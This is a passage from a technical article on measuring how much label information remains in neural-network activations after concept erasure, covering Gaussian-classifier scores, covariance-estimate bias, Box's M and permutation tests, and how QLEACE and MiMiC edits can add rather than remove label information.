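The two averages differ only in the denominator. The mixture $m$ includes the term $p_kg_k$, so $g_k/m$ is at most $1/p_k$ and the first average is at most $H(Z)$. The single Gaussian $g$ doesn't include such a term, so $g_k/g$ can grow with every added coordinate. This is why $I_G$ reached about 86 nats for 768 copies of the running example, whereas the classifier's score can't exceed 0.693 nats.

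A low score doesn't show that little information remains. In the parity example, both fitted Gaussians are the same, so the classifier always predicts the class probabilities and its score is zero. The score can even be negative with unlimited data. In the outlier example, where 1% of class 2 comes from a much wider Gaussian, the fitted variances are 1 and 1.99. The classifier treats moderately large values as evidence for class 2, although they are about equally common in both classes. Its score is about $-0.013$ nats, so a constant guess would do better. A negative score is still a valid lower bound, but it is uninformative because mutual information is never negative.

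### Reported scores on BERT

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues chose this classifier for their study of word representations partly because they had to fit it only once. After fitting it on all 768 BERT coordinates, they could obtain the classifier for any subset by selecting the relevant entries of the means and covariances. To avoid singular covariances when a class had too few examples, they combined each sample covariance with a prior centred on a diagonal matrix. They then selected 50 coordinates, choosing each by its effect on the held-out log-likelihood.

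Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found that their scores sometimes fell as they added coordinates, so they reported the highest score reached by any subset so far. This is reasonable because adding coordinates can't reduce the true information. But taking the maximum of many noisy scores on the same data biases the result upwards, so a strict lower bound requires choosing the subset on one dataset and scoring it on another.

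By this measure, roughly 35 well-chosen coordinates of BERT were enough to encode most of the information about a typical grammatical property, compared with about 10 for fastText. Stańczak and colleagues later scored the Gaussian classifier on random subsets of BERT's coordinates, drawing 100 subsets of each size for every combination of language and property. The table gives the average score divided by the label's entropy, so perfect prediction would score 1 and a constant guess scores 0.

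| Coordinates | Gaussian classifier | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.15 | −0.28 |
| 50 | −1.20 | −0.18 |
| 100 | −3.97 | −0.06 |
| 250 | −61.70 | 0.24 |
| 500 | −413.80 | 0.59 |
| 768 | −1067.08 | 0.78 |

The linear probe has negative scores for a different reason. The researchers trained it on all 768 coordinates and then set the missing ones to zero. With every coordinate available, it recovered 78% of the label's entropy, so the Gaussian classifier's score failed to reflect information that was present. The Gaussian classifier's scores at 768 coordinates had a standard deviation of 2,420 across experiments, more than twice the size of their average, so some combinations must have done far worse than others.

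The Gaussian classifier often predicted the label well despite its low scores. Stańczak and colleagues found that it tended to be more accurate than their own probes, and they attribute the low scores to poor calibration, meaning that its predicted probabilities didn't match how often it was right. The classifier adds up evidence over hundreds of coordinates, so slight errors in the fitted covariances in many directions can make the total extreme. For a balanced binary label, a score of $-1067$ corresponds to an average loss of about 740 nats. A classifier that was right 95% of the time could have this loss if it assigned the true class a probability of around $e^{-14{,}800}$ in the other 5% of cases.

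Stańczak and colleagues also take the falling scores as confirmation that some coordinates aren't Gaussian, but errors in the estimated covariances could lower the scores too.

A simple repair is to multiply the classifier's log-odds by a constant from 0 to 1, chosen on a separate set of examples. Multiplying by zero gives equal odds, which is the best constant guess for a balanced label, so the adjusted score can't be negative on the examples used to choose the constant. On other new data, the score is still a lower bound in expectation. This would keep most of the benefit of an accurate but overconfident classifier, although it can't recover information that the Gaussian model misses.

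Without any repair, a score of $-1067$ at least makes the failure obvious. If an auditor computed $I_G$ from the same badly estimated covariances, the errors would tend to inflate it, and the activations would appear to contain a great deal of label information.

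## Estimating the covariance part from limited data

Two samples from the same distribution almost never have the same covariance matrix. The covariance part can't be negative, so when the true covariances are equal, these chance differences can only raise the estimate. With 768 coordinates and 7,200 examples, the estimate for two identical Gaussian classes is about 23 nats of label information, even though a balanced binary label has only 0.693 nats of entropy.

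### The size of the bias

Let $n$ be the number of examples and $n_k$ the number in class $k$. The plug-in estimate puts the sample covariances $S_k$ and their weighted average $S_W$ into the formula for the covariance part. Suppose every class is Gaussian with the same covariance, so that the true value is zero. Whitening with the true covariance changes nothing, so we can write $S_k=I+\Delta_k$, where $\Delta_k$ is sampling error. For small errors,

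$$\log\det(I+\Delta_k)\approx \mathrm{tr}\,\Delta_k-\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Delta_k^2 .$$

The first term has mean zero. In the second, $\mathrm{tr}\,\Delta_k^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $\Delta_k$. The $d$ diagonal entries each have variance $2/n_k$ and the other $d(d-1)$ each have variance $1/n_k$, so the sum has mean $d(d+1)/n_k$. The log-determinant of $S_k$ is therefore too low by $d(d+1)/(2n_k)$ on average. The pooled covariance uses all $n$ examples, so its log-determinant is too low by only $d(d+1)/(2n)$.

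The estimate weights class $k$ by $n_k/n$, so each class contributes $d(d+1)/(2n)$ whatever its size. The bias is

$$\tfrac12\Big[K\,\frac{d(d+1)}{2n}-\frac{d(d+1)}{2n}\Big]=\frac{(K-1)\,d(d+1)}{4n}.$$

This is only the leading term, and it becomes inaccurate when $d$ is a sizeable fraction of the number of examples in a class. Cai, Liang and Zhou (2013), in *Law of Log Determinant of Sample Covariance Matrix and Optimal Estimation*, give the exact average error of a Gaussian log-determinant, which is close to $\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log(1-i/\nu)$ with $\nu=n_k-1$. The table applies their result to two equally common classes with identical covariances.

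| Coordinates | Examples | Leading formula (nats) | Average plug-in value (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7,200 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 100 | 7,200 | 0.351 | 0.356 |
| 768 | 100,000 | 1.48 | 1.49 |
| 768 | 7,200 | 20.5 | 23.0 |
| 768 | 2,000 | 74 | 129 |
| 768 | 1,600 | 92 | 222 |

With 7,200 examples and more than about 140 coordinates, the bias alone exceeds the entropy of the label. Reducing the bias below 0.01 nats with 768 coordinates would take about 15 million examples.

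### Classes with fewer examples than dimensions

The estimate is infinite when a class has no more examples than there are dimensions, which can happen even in a fairly large dataset. If a tenth of 7,200 examples are toxic, the 720 toxic activations are too few for 768 dimensions. The leading formula still gives 20.5 nats, because it doesn't depend on how the examples divide between classes.

Adding a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the diagonal makes the estimate finite, but its value then depends on the arbitrary choice of $\varepsilon$. With 400 examples in each of two classes, each class covariance has rank 399, so it has no variance in 369 of the 768 directions, while the pooled covariance has variance in all of them. Making $\varepsilon$ ten times smaller therefore raises the estimate by about 425 nats. Cai, Liang and Zhou prove that when the dimension $d$ exceeds the sample size $n$,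 no method can estimate a log-determinant consistently, even if the true covariance is known to be a multiple of the identity.

*Homogeneity Test of Several High-Dimensional Covariance Matrices for Stationary Processes under Non-normality* (2020) replaces each determinant with the sum of all the entries of $S_k$, which is the variance of the sum of the coordinates. This works in any number of dimensions, but it compares the classes along a single direction.

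### Box's M

Statisticians have long used almost the same quantity to test whether several groups have equal covariances. The usual statistic, which Box proposed in 1949, is

$$M=(n-K)\log\det S_W-\sum_k(n_k-1)\log\det S_k .$$

$M$ is $2n$ times the plug-in covariance part, except that it uses degrees of freedom in place of sample sizes. According to R Documentation's *Box's M test for equality of two or more covariance matrices*, Box made that change because the original likelihood-ratio statistic could give small groups too much weight.

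If the classes are Gaussian with equal covariances, and $d$ is small compared with the class sizes, $M$ approximately follows a chi-square distribution with $(K-1)d(d+1)/2$ degrees of freedom. The mean of this distribution equals its degrees of freedom, and dividing that mean by $2n$ gives the bias formula again. Two classes and ten coordinates give 55 degrees of freedom and a 5% critical value of 73.3. With 7,200 examples, that critical value corresponds to a plug-in value of 0.0051 nats.

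Box also multiplied $M$ by a factor $1-c$ to improve the approximation. Under the formula in Friendly and Sigal (2018), *Visualizing Tests for Equality of Covariance Matrices*, $c$ is close to $d/n$ for two large classes of equal size. Dividing the leading bias by $1-c$ gives 23.0 nats for 768 coordinates and 7,200 examples, which matches the table. For 2,000 examples it gives 120 nats, compared with a true average of 129. Jiang and Yang (2013), in *Central Limit Theorems for Classical Likelihood Ratio Tests for High-Dimensional Normal Distributions*, recommend a normal approximation over the chi-square one when the dimension grows in proportion to the sample size.

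A bigger problem for activations is that the test is very sensitive to non-Gaussian data. In *Testing Hypotheses about Covariance Matrices in General MANOVA Designs*, Sattler, Bathke and Pauly (2019) simulated two groups in five dimensions, 20,000 times per setting. The groups had identical covariances, so a test at the 5% level should reject equality in 5% of runs. The table compares Box's M with one of their tests, which compares the covariance entries directly and finds its critical value by resampling.

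| Data | Box's M, 50 examples | Box's M, 500 examples | Resampling test, 50 | Resampling test, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 6.4% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 5.2% |
| Skewed Gaussian | 10.8% | 9.4% | 5.9% | 4.9% |
| Gamma | 27.1% | 32.5% | 4.9% | 4.6% |

More data doesn't correct the error that excess kurtosis causes in Box's M. For a coordinate with excess kurtosis $\kappa_4$, the sampling variance of its estimated variance is proportional to $(2+\kappa_4)/n_k$, while the test assumes $2/n_k$. The simulated gamma variables have an excess kurtosis of 3, so this sampling variance is 2.5 times what the test assumes, at any sample size. The excess kurtosis measured in one language model is far higher, at 81.

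A tiny p-value is weak evidence of unequal covariances. *Linear classification methods for multivariate repeated measures data* (2023) reports a test statistic of 1,789.9 on 36 degrees of freedom, but notes that non-normality might explain it and uses plots of the log-determinants and eigenvalues instead.

### Subtracting the bias

The easiest remedy is to calculate the bias and subtract it. Ince and colleagues include such an analytic correction in their Gaussian entropy estimates. It works well for Gaussian classes with equal covariances. With 768 coordinates and 7,200 examples, the plug-in value averages 23.0 nats, but its standard deviation across samples is only about 0.06, so subtracting 23.0 gives a result close to the true value of zero.

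The trouble is that a 3% error in the correction is as large as the entropy of the label. For non-Gaussian classes that share one distribution, the derivation above gives a leading bias of

$$\frac{K-1}{4n}\Big(\mathbb E\|x\|^4-d\Big),$$

where $x$ is a whitened activation with its class mean subtracted. The bias thus depends on how much the lengths of the activations vary. In 768 dimensions, the squared length of a whitened Gaussian vector has a standard deviation of about 5% of its mean. If the figure were 18%, the bias would rise by about 3%.

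Outliers can make the correction fail even in ten dimensions. Suppose 1% of the activations in both classes come from a Gaussian with ten times the standard deviation in every coordinate. With 7,200 examples, the average plug-in value rises from 0.004 to roughly 0.1 nats. Subtracting the Gaussian bias would leave almost all of this, a value close to the 0.112 nats of the running example.

The correction also assumes equal covariances, which is what the estimate is meant to test. If one class has four times the variance of the other in every direction, the leading bias is 36% smaller than the formula gives, so subtracting the full amount makes the estimate too low.

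### Shrinkage

Shrinkage replaces a sample covariance with a weighted average of that covariance and a simpler target matrix. *Multilevel maximum likelihood estimation with application to covariance matrices* (2017) describes Ledoit and Wolf's version, in which the target is a multiple of the identity and the weight minimises the squared error of the matrix entries. This keeps the determinants positive, but good estimates of the entries don't guarantee a good log-determinant, which depends heavily on the smallest eigenvalues. *Eigenvector distributions and optimal shrinkage estimators for large covariance and precision matrices* (2024) reports a related difficulty, with existing shrinkage methods performing well for the covariance but worse for its inverse.

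Shrinking each class's covariance separately can also produce different estimates for two classes with the same true covariance, because a small class usually gets more shrinkage than a large one.

One can avoid this by shrinking every class covariance towards the pooled covariance by the same amount, using $(1-\gamma)S_k+\gamma S_W$. But for two equally common classes, this shrinkage multiplies every whitened variance difference $a_i$ by $1-\gamma$, whether the difference is real or due to chance. With $\gamma=0.5$, the 23 nats of noise fall to about 5. The contribution of a real direction with a four-to-one variance ratio also falls, from 0.112 nats to 0.024.

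Zhouyin and Liu (2021), in *Understanding Neural Networks with Logarithm Determinant Entropy Estimator*, add the identity to a scaled covariance to measure entropy in wide network layers. In their tests on Gaussian vectors with up to 1,000 coordinates, their estimate of mutual information rose and fell with the true value but stayed above zero when the vectors were independent. Such an estimate may help compare layers, but it can't show that an eraser has worked.

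### Projecting onto a few directions

Reducing the activations to ten coordinates cuts the bias from 23 nats to 0.004, provided the choice of coordinates doesn't depend on the data used for the estimate. Otherwise the chosen coordinates tend to be directions in which the classes differ by chance. With two identical Gaussian classes, 768 coordinates and 7,200 examples, the most extreme direction has a sample variance ratio of about 4.2. The ten most extreme directions would appear to contribute about 1.1 nats, well above the entropy of the label.

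The remedy is to choose the directions on one part of the data and measure the variances on another. *A Compound Decision Approach to Covariance Matrix Estimation* (2020) describes NERCOME, a covariance estimator that does this by splitting the samples randomly into two groups, taking the eigenvectors from one and the eigenvalues from the other, and averaging the result over 50 splits.

The estimate misses any difference outside the chosen directions. A fixed linear projection can't raise the true covariance part, so a low value may only mean that the selection step failed. Choosing the principal components with the most variance is especially risky. In Friendly and Sigal's example of four measurements on three species of iris, the first two components account for 98% of the variance, but the last two show more pronounced differences in correlation.

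### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test uses the data to find how large the estimate would be by chance. It shuffles the labels among the activations, recomputes the estimate, and repeats this perhaps 999 times. Shuffling keeps the outliers and the class sizes but breaks any relation between activation and label. If $b$ of the 999 shuffled values are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is $(b+1)/1000$. A help page from the University of Oslo describes software that offers this test for Box's M.

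The test needs neither a Gaussian assumption nor a bias correction. The analytic correction depends only on the number of coordinates and the class sizes, so it would subtract the same amount from the real and the shuffled values. Ince and colleagues add that, for other estimators, correcting the bias can weaken a test by making the estimate more variable.

One can estimate the size of the effect by subtracting the average value for shuffled labels from the value for the real labels. This handles heavy tails better than the analytic formula, but it is exact only when the label has no effect. In 768 dimensions, it still requires subtracting one large number from another.

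Shuffling tests whether the activations have the same distribution in every class, so it can also produce a small p-value when classes have equal covariances but different tails. Sattler and colleagues point out a similar limitation in an earlier resampling test, which required certain fourth moments to be equal across groups. This limitation matters less when checking an eraser than it would elsewhere, because any difference in distribution means that label information remains.

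A valid test can still miss real differences. *Optimal rank-based tests for homogeneity of scatter* (2008) reports that a bootstrapped likelihood-ratio test is valid but performs very poorly on non-Gaussian data.

### Mean differences on new data

After LEACE, a small difference between the class means remains on new data. Aimoldin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting a Shift Is Not Enough*, calculated how large it should be.

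Suppose there are two Gaussian classes with the same covariance and $m$ fitting examples each. After whitening, their means differ by a distance $\theta$. Define the signal-to-noise ratio $\kappa=m\theta^2/2$. LEACE deletes the direction of the sample mean difference, which isn't quite the true direction. The expected share of the squared mean distance left on new data is

$$(d-1)\,\mathbb E\Big[\frac{1}{d+2J}\Big],\qquad J\sim\mathrm{Poisson}(\kappa/2),$$

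which lies between $(d-1)/(d+\kappa)$ and $d/(d+\kappa)$. To see why, scale the sample mean difference so that its noise has variance 1 in every coordinate. Its squared length then averages $d+\kappa$, with $d$ coming from noise and $\kappa$ from the true difference. The share left behind is roughly the share due to noise.

With 768 coordinates, 3,600 examples per class and $\theta=2$, LEACE leaves about 9.6% of the squared distance. A linear classifier given the remaining direction would be right about 62% of the time, compared with 84% before erasure. The true mean part is then 0.046 nats. As $\theta$ grows, the remaining squared distance approaches $2d/m$, in line with what He and colleagues found, so the mean part never exceeds about 0.05 nats.

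A better linear eraser wouldn't solve this. Aimoldin and colleagues prove that no linear map that deletes one direction and is the same for both classes can guarantee a smaller expected residual for every possible direction of the mean difference. Detecting a difference takes far less data than removing it. With $d=256$ and $\kappa=128$, a test at the 5% level detects the difference 99.9% of the time, but the best such map leaves about two thirds of the squared distance. A significant mean difference on new data therefore doesn't imply a mistake in the eraser.

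The label-using map needs as much data. Subtracting the sample mean difference leaves a share of $d/\kappa$, which is worse than no edit when $\kappa<d$. Multiplying the subtracted difference by $\kappa/(d+\kappa)$ reduces the share to $d/(d+\kappa)$.

The sample size in these formulas is the number of independent examples. Aimoldin and colleagues tried to remove the average difference between two devices used to record sleeping people. Fitting on 128 segments from one person left 69% of the squared difference in new people, whereas fitting on 32 people left 12.5%. The same problem is likely with language-model activations when many tokens come from a few documents.

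The plug-in estimate of the mean part is also biased, by about $(K-1)d/(2n)$. On 7,200 held-out examples with 768 coordinates, it would average 0.056 nats even if the true means were equal. Adding the largest residual that LEACE should leave brings the expected value to about 0.11 nats. Centring each class on its own held-out mean avoids this problem in the covariance part. Centring both classes on a shared mean would add the remaining difference between their means to the class covariances.

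### A procedure for erased activations

The following procedure for a binary label combines projection with shuffling. The numbers are for an example with 7,200 activations, 3,600 from each class, that were not used to fit the eraser.

1. Set aside 2,400 activations for choosing directions and 4,800 for the estimate. Keep all activations from one document or person in the same part.
2. Apply the fitted eraser to both parts and drop the directions it has collapsed.
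3. On the 2,400, reduce the activations to 50 principal components without using the labels. In all 768 dimensions, chance alone would produce variance ratios of up to about 29 between identical Gaussian classes. In 50 dimensions the figure is about 1.8.
4. Still on the 2,400, whiten with the pooled covariance and keep the ten directions with the largest $|a_i|$.
5. On the 4,800, project onto these directions and compute the mean part and the covariance part separately.
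6. Shuffle the labels of the 4,800 and repeat step 5, 999 times. If every activation from a document has the same label, shuffle the labels of whole documents.
7. For each part, report the real value, the average shuffled value and the p-value.

Differences can lie in components with little variance, so it is worth repeating steps 3 to 7 on a few other blocks of 50 components. These blocks need to be chosen in advance, and the threshold needs to be stricter to allow for the extra tests.

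If the projected activations are Gaussian with equal covariances, the covariance part should average about 0.006 nats and exceed 0.008 in only 5% of cases. A single direction with twice the variance in one class as in the other would add 0.029 nats, which the test would easily detect if step 4 had selected that direction. If only the mean part is significant, that suggests the eraser needed more fitting data. If the covariance part is significant, a held-out Gaussian classifier on the same ten coordinates can give a lower bound on the label information.

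## Quadratic erasure with a separate map for each class

An auditor who finds a significant covariance part after LEACE may want an eraser that equalises the class covariances as well as the class means. Quirke and Belrose built one in February 2025. It removes all label information when the classes are Gaussian, but on other data it can make the label easier to predict than before.

### The theorem for polynomial predictors

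A polynomial predictor of degree $N$ computes each class's score as a polynomial in the coordinates of the activation:

$$\eta(x)=b+\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ \sum_{i_1,\dots,i_n}A^{(n)}_{i_1\dots i_n}\,x_{i_1}\cdots x_{i_n}.$$

Degree 1 gives a linear predictor and degree 2 a quadratic one. A class moment of order $n$ is the average of a product of $n$ coordinates within the class, $\mathbb E[x_{i_1}\cdots x_{i_n}\mid Z=k]$. Quirke and Belrose prove two statements:

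- If all classes have the same moments of every order up to $N$, no polynomial predictor of degree $N$ has a lower expected loss than the best constant, for any loss that is convex in the prediction.
- If a constant minimises the expected loss among polynomial predictors of degree $N$, then all classes have the same moments up to order $N$, provided the loss meets a condition on its derivatives.

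The first proof is the same as for linear predictors, except that a predictor's average score in a class depends on the class moments up to order $N$ instead of only the class mean.

The second statement requires the derivative of the loss with respect to an incorrect class's score to be bounded, never zero, and independent of which other class is correct. Cross-entropy meets this condition because the derivative is the probability that the predictor assigns to the incorrect class. The rest of the second proof also follows the linear case. If the average of some product of coordinates differs between classes, a small change in that product's coefficient gives a lower loss than the best constant predictor.

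Equalising third moments would impose nearly 76 million more conditions on activations with 768 coordinates, which is a practical reason to stop at degree 2. But a predictor of degree 3 can still succeed after quadratic erasure, as it does on three-bit parity.

### How QLEACE chooses its maps

The theorem requires all classes to have the same mean and covariance but doesn't specify their values. QLEACE uses the values that minimize the mean squared change to the activations.

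The relevant measure is the squared 2-Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest mean squared change that turns one distribution into another. For two Gaussians it is

$$W_2^2=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\mathrm{tr}\Big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2\big(\Sigma_1^{1/2}\Sigma_2\Sigma_1^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big).$$

On a line, this is $(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2+(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2$, where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations. The Wasserstein barycentre of several distributions is the one with the smallest average squared distance to them, weighted here by the class probabilities. QLEACE finds the barycentre of Gaussians that have the class means and covariances, and then moves every class to its mean and covariance:

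1. Estimate $p_k$, $\mu_k$ and $\Sigma_k$ from labelled activations.
2. Take the overall mean $\mu$ as the common mean. For the common covariance, find the positive definite matrix $\bar\Sigma$ that satisfies

$$\bar\Sigma=\sum_k p_k\big(\bar\Sigma^{1/2}\Sigma_k\bar\Sigma^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}.$$

3. Replace each activation in class $k$ with

$$T_k(x)=\mu+A_k(x-\mu_k),\qquad A_k=\Sigma_k^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_k^{1/2}\bar\Sigma\,\Sigma_k^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Sigma_k^{-1/2}.$$

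Multiplying out $A_k\Sigma_kA_k$ gives $\bar\Sigma$, so every class ends with the same covariance.

In one dimension, QLEACE gives every class the same standard deviation, the weighted average of the class standard deviations. In the running example these are 1 and 2, so both become 1.5. QLEACE multiplies class 1 by 1.5 and class 2 by 0.75, for a mean squared change of 0.25. Moving both to the pooled standard deviation of 1.58 would also equalise them, but with a slightly larger mean squared change of 0.257. Both classes are Gaussian, so after the edit they have the same distribution and the label information falls from 0.093 nats to zero.

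The softer XOR pattern works the same way. Its two classes have variances 1.6 and 0.4 along one diagonal and 0.4 and 1.6 along the other. Averaging the standard deviations along each diagonal gives about 0.95, so $\bar\Sigma$ is 0.9 times the identity.

When the class covariances have different eigenvectors, the equation for $\bar\Sigma$ is harder to solve. According to *Fixed-point iterations for several dissimilarity measure barycenters in the Gaussian case* (2022), a closed form exists only for two distributions. For more classes, Quirke and Belrose use an iterative algorithm from *A fixed-point approach to barycenters in Wasserstein space* (2015), which proves that it converges to the Gaussian barycentre. The algorithm starts with a guess for $\bar\Sigma$, computes the optimal matrix from the guess to each class covariance, averages these matrices, and applies the average to the guess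 to get the next one. In the running example, it reaches 1.5 in one step from any starting point.

The maps come from formulas for Gaussians, but they are optimal for classes of any shape. Moving any distribution to a given mean and covariance requires at least the mean squared change that the Gaussian formula gives, and the affine map achieves this minimum. So no other edit equalises the class means and covariances with a smaller mean squared change.

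If the class covariances are already equal, every $A_k$ is the identity and QLEACE becomes the label-using map. The formula requires every class covariance to be invertible, so if a class has too few examples, one has to reduce the dimension or regularise the covariance first.

### MiMiC moves one class onto the other

In 2024, Singh and colleagues derived MiMiC (minimally modified counterfactuals), a steering method closely related to QLEACE. It transforms the source class to match the destination class's mean and covariance, and leaves the destination class unchanged. It uses the same formula for $A_k$, with the destination's covariance in place of $\bar\Sigma$.

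For two classes, QLEACE can be written in terms of MiMiC. Let $B$ be the matrix that MiMiC uses to move class 1 onto class 2. QLEACE's matrix for class 1 is then

$$A_1=p_1I+p_2B ,$$

so class 1 goes a share $p_2$ of the way to class 2, and class 2 comes the rest of the way. In the running example $B$ is 2 and $A_1$ is 1.5. MiMiC's mean squared change is 0.5, twice that of QLEACE. If the source class is rare, the difference is small. When toxic comments make up a tenth of the data, moving only the toxic class costs about 11% more than QLEACE.

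Singh and colleagues tested MiMiC on short biographies, training a logistic regression to predict each person's profession from a language model's activations. They measured how much more often the classifier predicted the correct profession for one gender than for the other. The table gives the root mean square of this gap over 28 professions.

| Model | Original | LEACE | Means matched by a shift | MiMiC |
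|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.155 | 0.137 | 0.141 | 0.093 |
| GPT-2 | 0.168 | 0.093 | 0.094 | 0.070 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.143 | 0.133 | 0.139 | 0.085 |

MiMiC reduced the gap most in all three models and lowered the accuracy of the profession classifier by at most 1.6 points. Matching covariances can help even with a linear classifier because the classifier compares scores. If one group's scores are more spread out, two groups with the same average score can still exceed a competing score at different rates. In a second test, on tweets in two dialects of American English, matching the covariances made little difference.

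These results show that covariance matching can make a classifier fairer, but they don't measure leakage. Singh and colleagues came closest to testing for leakage when they counted neighbours. After MiMiC, about 52% of a biography's 128 nearest neighbours shared its gender label, as expected by chance. A trained MLP might still have found a difference, but they didn't report such a test.

Singh and colleagues had no true labels for new inputs in their experiments, so they used an MLP with one hidden layer to predict gender from the activation, with 96.8% accuracy, and moved the activations it classified as male. The edit therefore depends only on the activation, so it can't add information about the true label. This guarantee is weak because the original activations already revealed gender almost completely.

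To reduce toxic text, the map was applied during generation whenever GPT-2's activation was closer to the toxic mean than to the harmless one. The highest toxicity score among 25 sampled continuations of each prompt, averaged over prompts, fell from 0.39 to 0.33 with a shift and to 0.29 with MiMiC. Perplexity under a larger model, a measure of how unnatural the text is, rose from 24.7 to 28.0 with the shift and to 30.7 with MiMiC.

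In *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026) argue that one Gaussian per class is too simple, because a concept such as harmfulness often forms several clusters. They model each class as a mixture of Gaussians and match the clusters of one class with those of the other. In the practical version, they drop the covariances and shift only the cluster means, because large covariance matrices estimated from activations are noisy and numerically unstable. QLEACE has the same problem, since it needs a full covariance matrix and its inverse square root for every class.

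### How an edit can reveal the label

QLEACE, like the label-using map, needs the true label of every activation, so it can add label information to the data.

A feature takes the values $-1$, $0$ and $1$ in two equally likely classes, with probabilities $(\tfrac14,\tfrac12,\tfrac14)$ in class A and $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$ in class B. Both means are zero, but the variances are $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac23$, so the standard deviations are 0.707 and 0.816. QLEACE rescales both classes to the average standard deviation, 0.762. The nonzero values become $\pm1.077$ in class A and $\pm0.933$ in class B, so any nonzero value now reveals the class.

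| | Before | After QLEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of class A | 0.500 | 0.580 |
| Variance of class B | 0.667 | 0.580 |
| Gaussian estimate (bits) | 0.007 | 0 |
| True label information (bits) | 0.021 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of the best classifier | 58% | 83% |

A nonzero value occurs 7 times in 12 and identifies the class with certainty. A zero occurs 5 times in 12 and leaves a 60% chance that the class is A, an uncertainty of 0.971 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore 5/12 × 0.971 ≈ 0.40 bits. Subtracting this from the initial 1 bit gives the 0.60 bits.

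The edit changed every value by less than 8%. It reduced the Gaussian estimate from almost zero to exactly zero, but the true label information rose almost thirtyfold. A quadratic probe would fail, as the theorem implies. The moments of the two classes first differ at order 4, where the averages of $x^4$ are 0.67 and 0.51.

The example is extreme because its values are exact. If the original values had Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the two sets of nonzero values would overlap after the edit, and the information would be roughly 0.2 bits, which is still many times what it was before the edit.

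Quirke and Belrose give a geometric version of the argument for images. Every pixel lies between 0 and 255, so all images lie in the same high-dimensional box. Each class's affine map turns this box into a differently shaped parallelepiped, and a point outside the parallelepiped of class $k$ can't belong to class $k$. An attacker can also use the fact that pixels in ordinary image files are whole numbers. Undoing the correct class's map returns whole numbers everywhere, while undoing another class's map almost never does. QLEACE can therefore, in principle, write almost the entire label into every image, if the edited pixels are stored precisely enough.

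Some activation vectors have a fixed norm, as face-recognition vectors often do. Such vectors lie on a sphere, and QLEACE turns the sphere into a different ellipsoid for each class. An attacker could then identify a vector's class by learning which ellipsoid it lies on.

### Evidence from ordinary datasets

The same thing happens with plain mean subtraction on real data. Researchers in medicine and other fields often use regression to subtract the influence of a nuisance variable, such as age, from every feature before they train a classifier. In *Confound-leakage*, Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2022) tested the extreme case in which the nuisance variable is the label the classifier must predict. For a class label, this procedure is the label-using map.

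In one test, a decision tree predicted a heart-disease label from two binary features. Subtracting a different mean in each class turned each feature's two values into four, two for each class. The tree's AUROC rose from 0.74 to 0.99, and the tree shrank from 117 nodes to 5 because the label had become so easy to predict.

In a second test, on data about a bank's customers, the edit raised a decision tree's AUROC from 0.75 to 0.98. Hamdan and colleagues then shuffled every feature so that it had no relation to the label. The tree was near chance without the edit, at 0.52, but again reached 0.98 with it, so the information could only have come from the edit. Across ten datasets, the edit improved MLPs on seven and decision trees on eight.

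In one experiment, a numerical target's estimated influence was subtracted from generated features that had nothing to do with the target. A random forest then explained 23% of the target's variance if the features were skewed and none if they were Gaussian. This fits the theory, since two Gaussian classes with equal covariances have the same distribution once their means agree.

An auditor could apply the shuffling test to QLEACE by shuffling the labels, fitting and applying the eraser with the shuffled labels, and training a new probe to predict them. If the probe beats a constant guess on held-out data, the edit is adding label information. If it doesn't, the result is less informative, because shuffled classes have almost equal covariances, so their maps differ much less than the maps for the real classes.

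### Image classifiers trained on erased data

Quirke and Belrose studied how neural networks learn when the simplest differences between classes are missing. Earlier work had suggested that networks use means and covariances first and higher moments only later. Quirke and Belrose therefore erased the class label from whole image datasets and trained new classifiers on the erased images. The activation here is the image itself, a vector of pixel values.

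The experiments used three image datasets. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten categories, CIFARNet is a similar collection, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. The classifiers ranged from MLPs and LeNet, an early convolutional network, to two modern designs, ConvNeXt V2 and Swin Transformer V2. The researchers varied the width and depth of the networks and trained each one with five random seeds.

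To measure how hard the erased data were to learn from, they used the prequential description length, which is the area under the curve of validation cross-entropy against training set size. A higher value means slower learning. If someone sent the labels in batches and encoded each batch with a network trained on the earlier ones, this area would correspond to the length of the message.

They also tried an alternative that has no maps at all. Gradient-based erasure treats every pixel of the dataset as an adjustable number. It starts from the original images and uses a standard optimiser, L-BFGS, to minimise a weighted sum of three terms:

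- the squared differences between the class means and the overall mean;
- the squared differences between the class covariances and the overall covariance;
- the squared distance between the edited images and the originals.

A sigmoid function keeps the pixels between 0 and 255. People can still easily recognise the edited images, whereas QLEACE makes them harder to recognise. But the method produces only an edited dataset, so it can't erase anything from a new image. A third variant, ALF-QLEACE, applies one approximate map to all classes.

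The table gives the description lengths for CIFAR-10 after the researchers had scaled every pixel to mean 0 and variance 1.

| Network | Unedited | LEACE | Gradient-based | QLEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 7.14 | 8.49 | 10.02 | 11.41 |
| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 8.71 | 8.68 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 5.37 | 1.67 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 9.29 | 9.08 |

QLEACE worked as intended on the MLP. The description length rose by 1.35 after LEACE and by 4.27 after QLEACE, so the MLP had evidently relied heavily on covariance differences. Its result after QLEACE varied by 0.00 between runs, as one would expect if the network learned almost nothing.

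ConvNeXt V2 showed the opposite. LEACE had little effect, but QLEACE cut the network's description length to a third of the original, meaning that it learned to classify the erased images from far fewer examples than the unedited ones. Because QLEACE had equalised the means and covariances, the network must have been using higher moments. It did so much better than on the original images that it was most likely using information added by the edit.

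The training curves support this explanation. For roughly the first 16 epochs (passes through the training data), ConvNeXt and Swin did worse on QLEACE's images than on LEACE's. Their loss then dropped suddenly and ended below the loss on unedited images. Quirke and Belrose call this backfiring. It is a stronger version of what EleutherAI had seen with mean subtraction.

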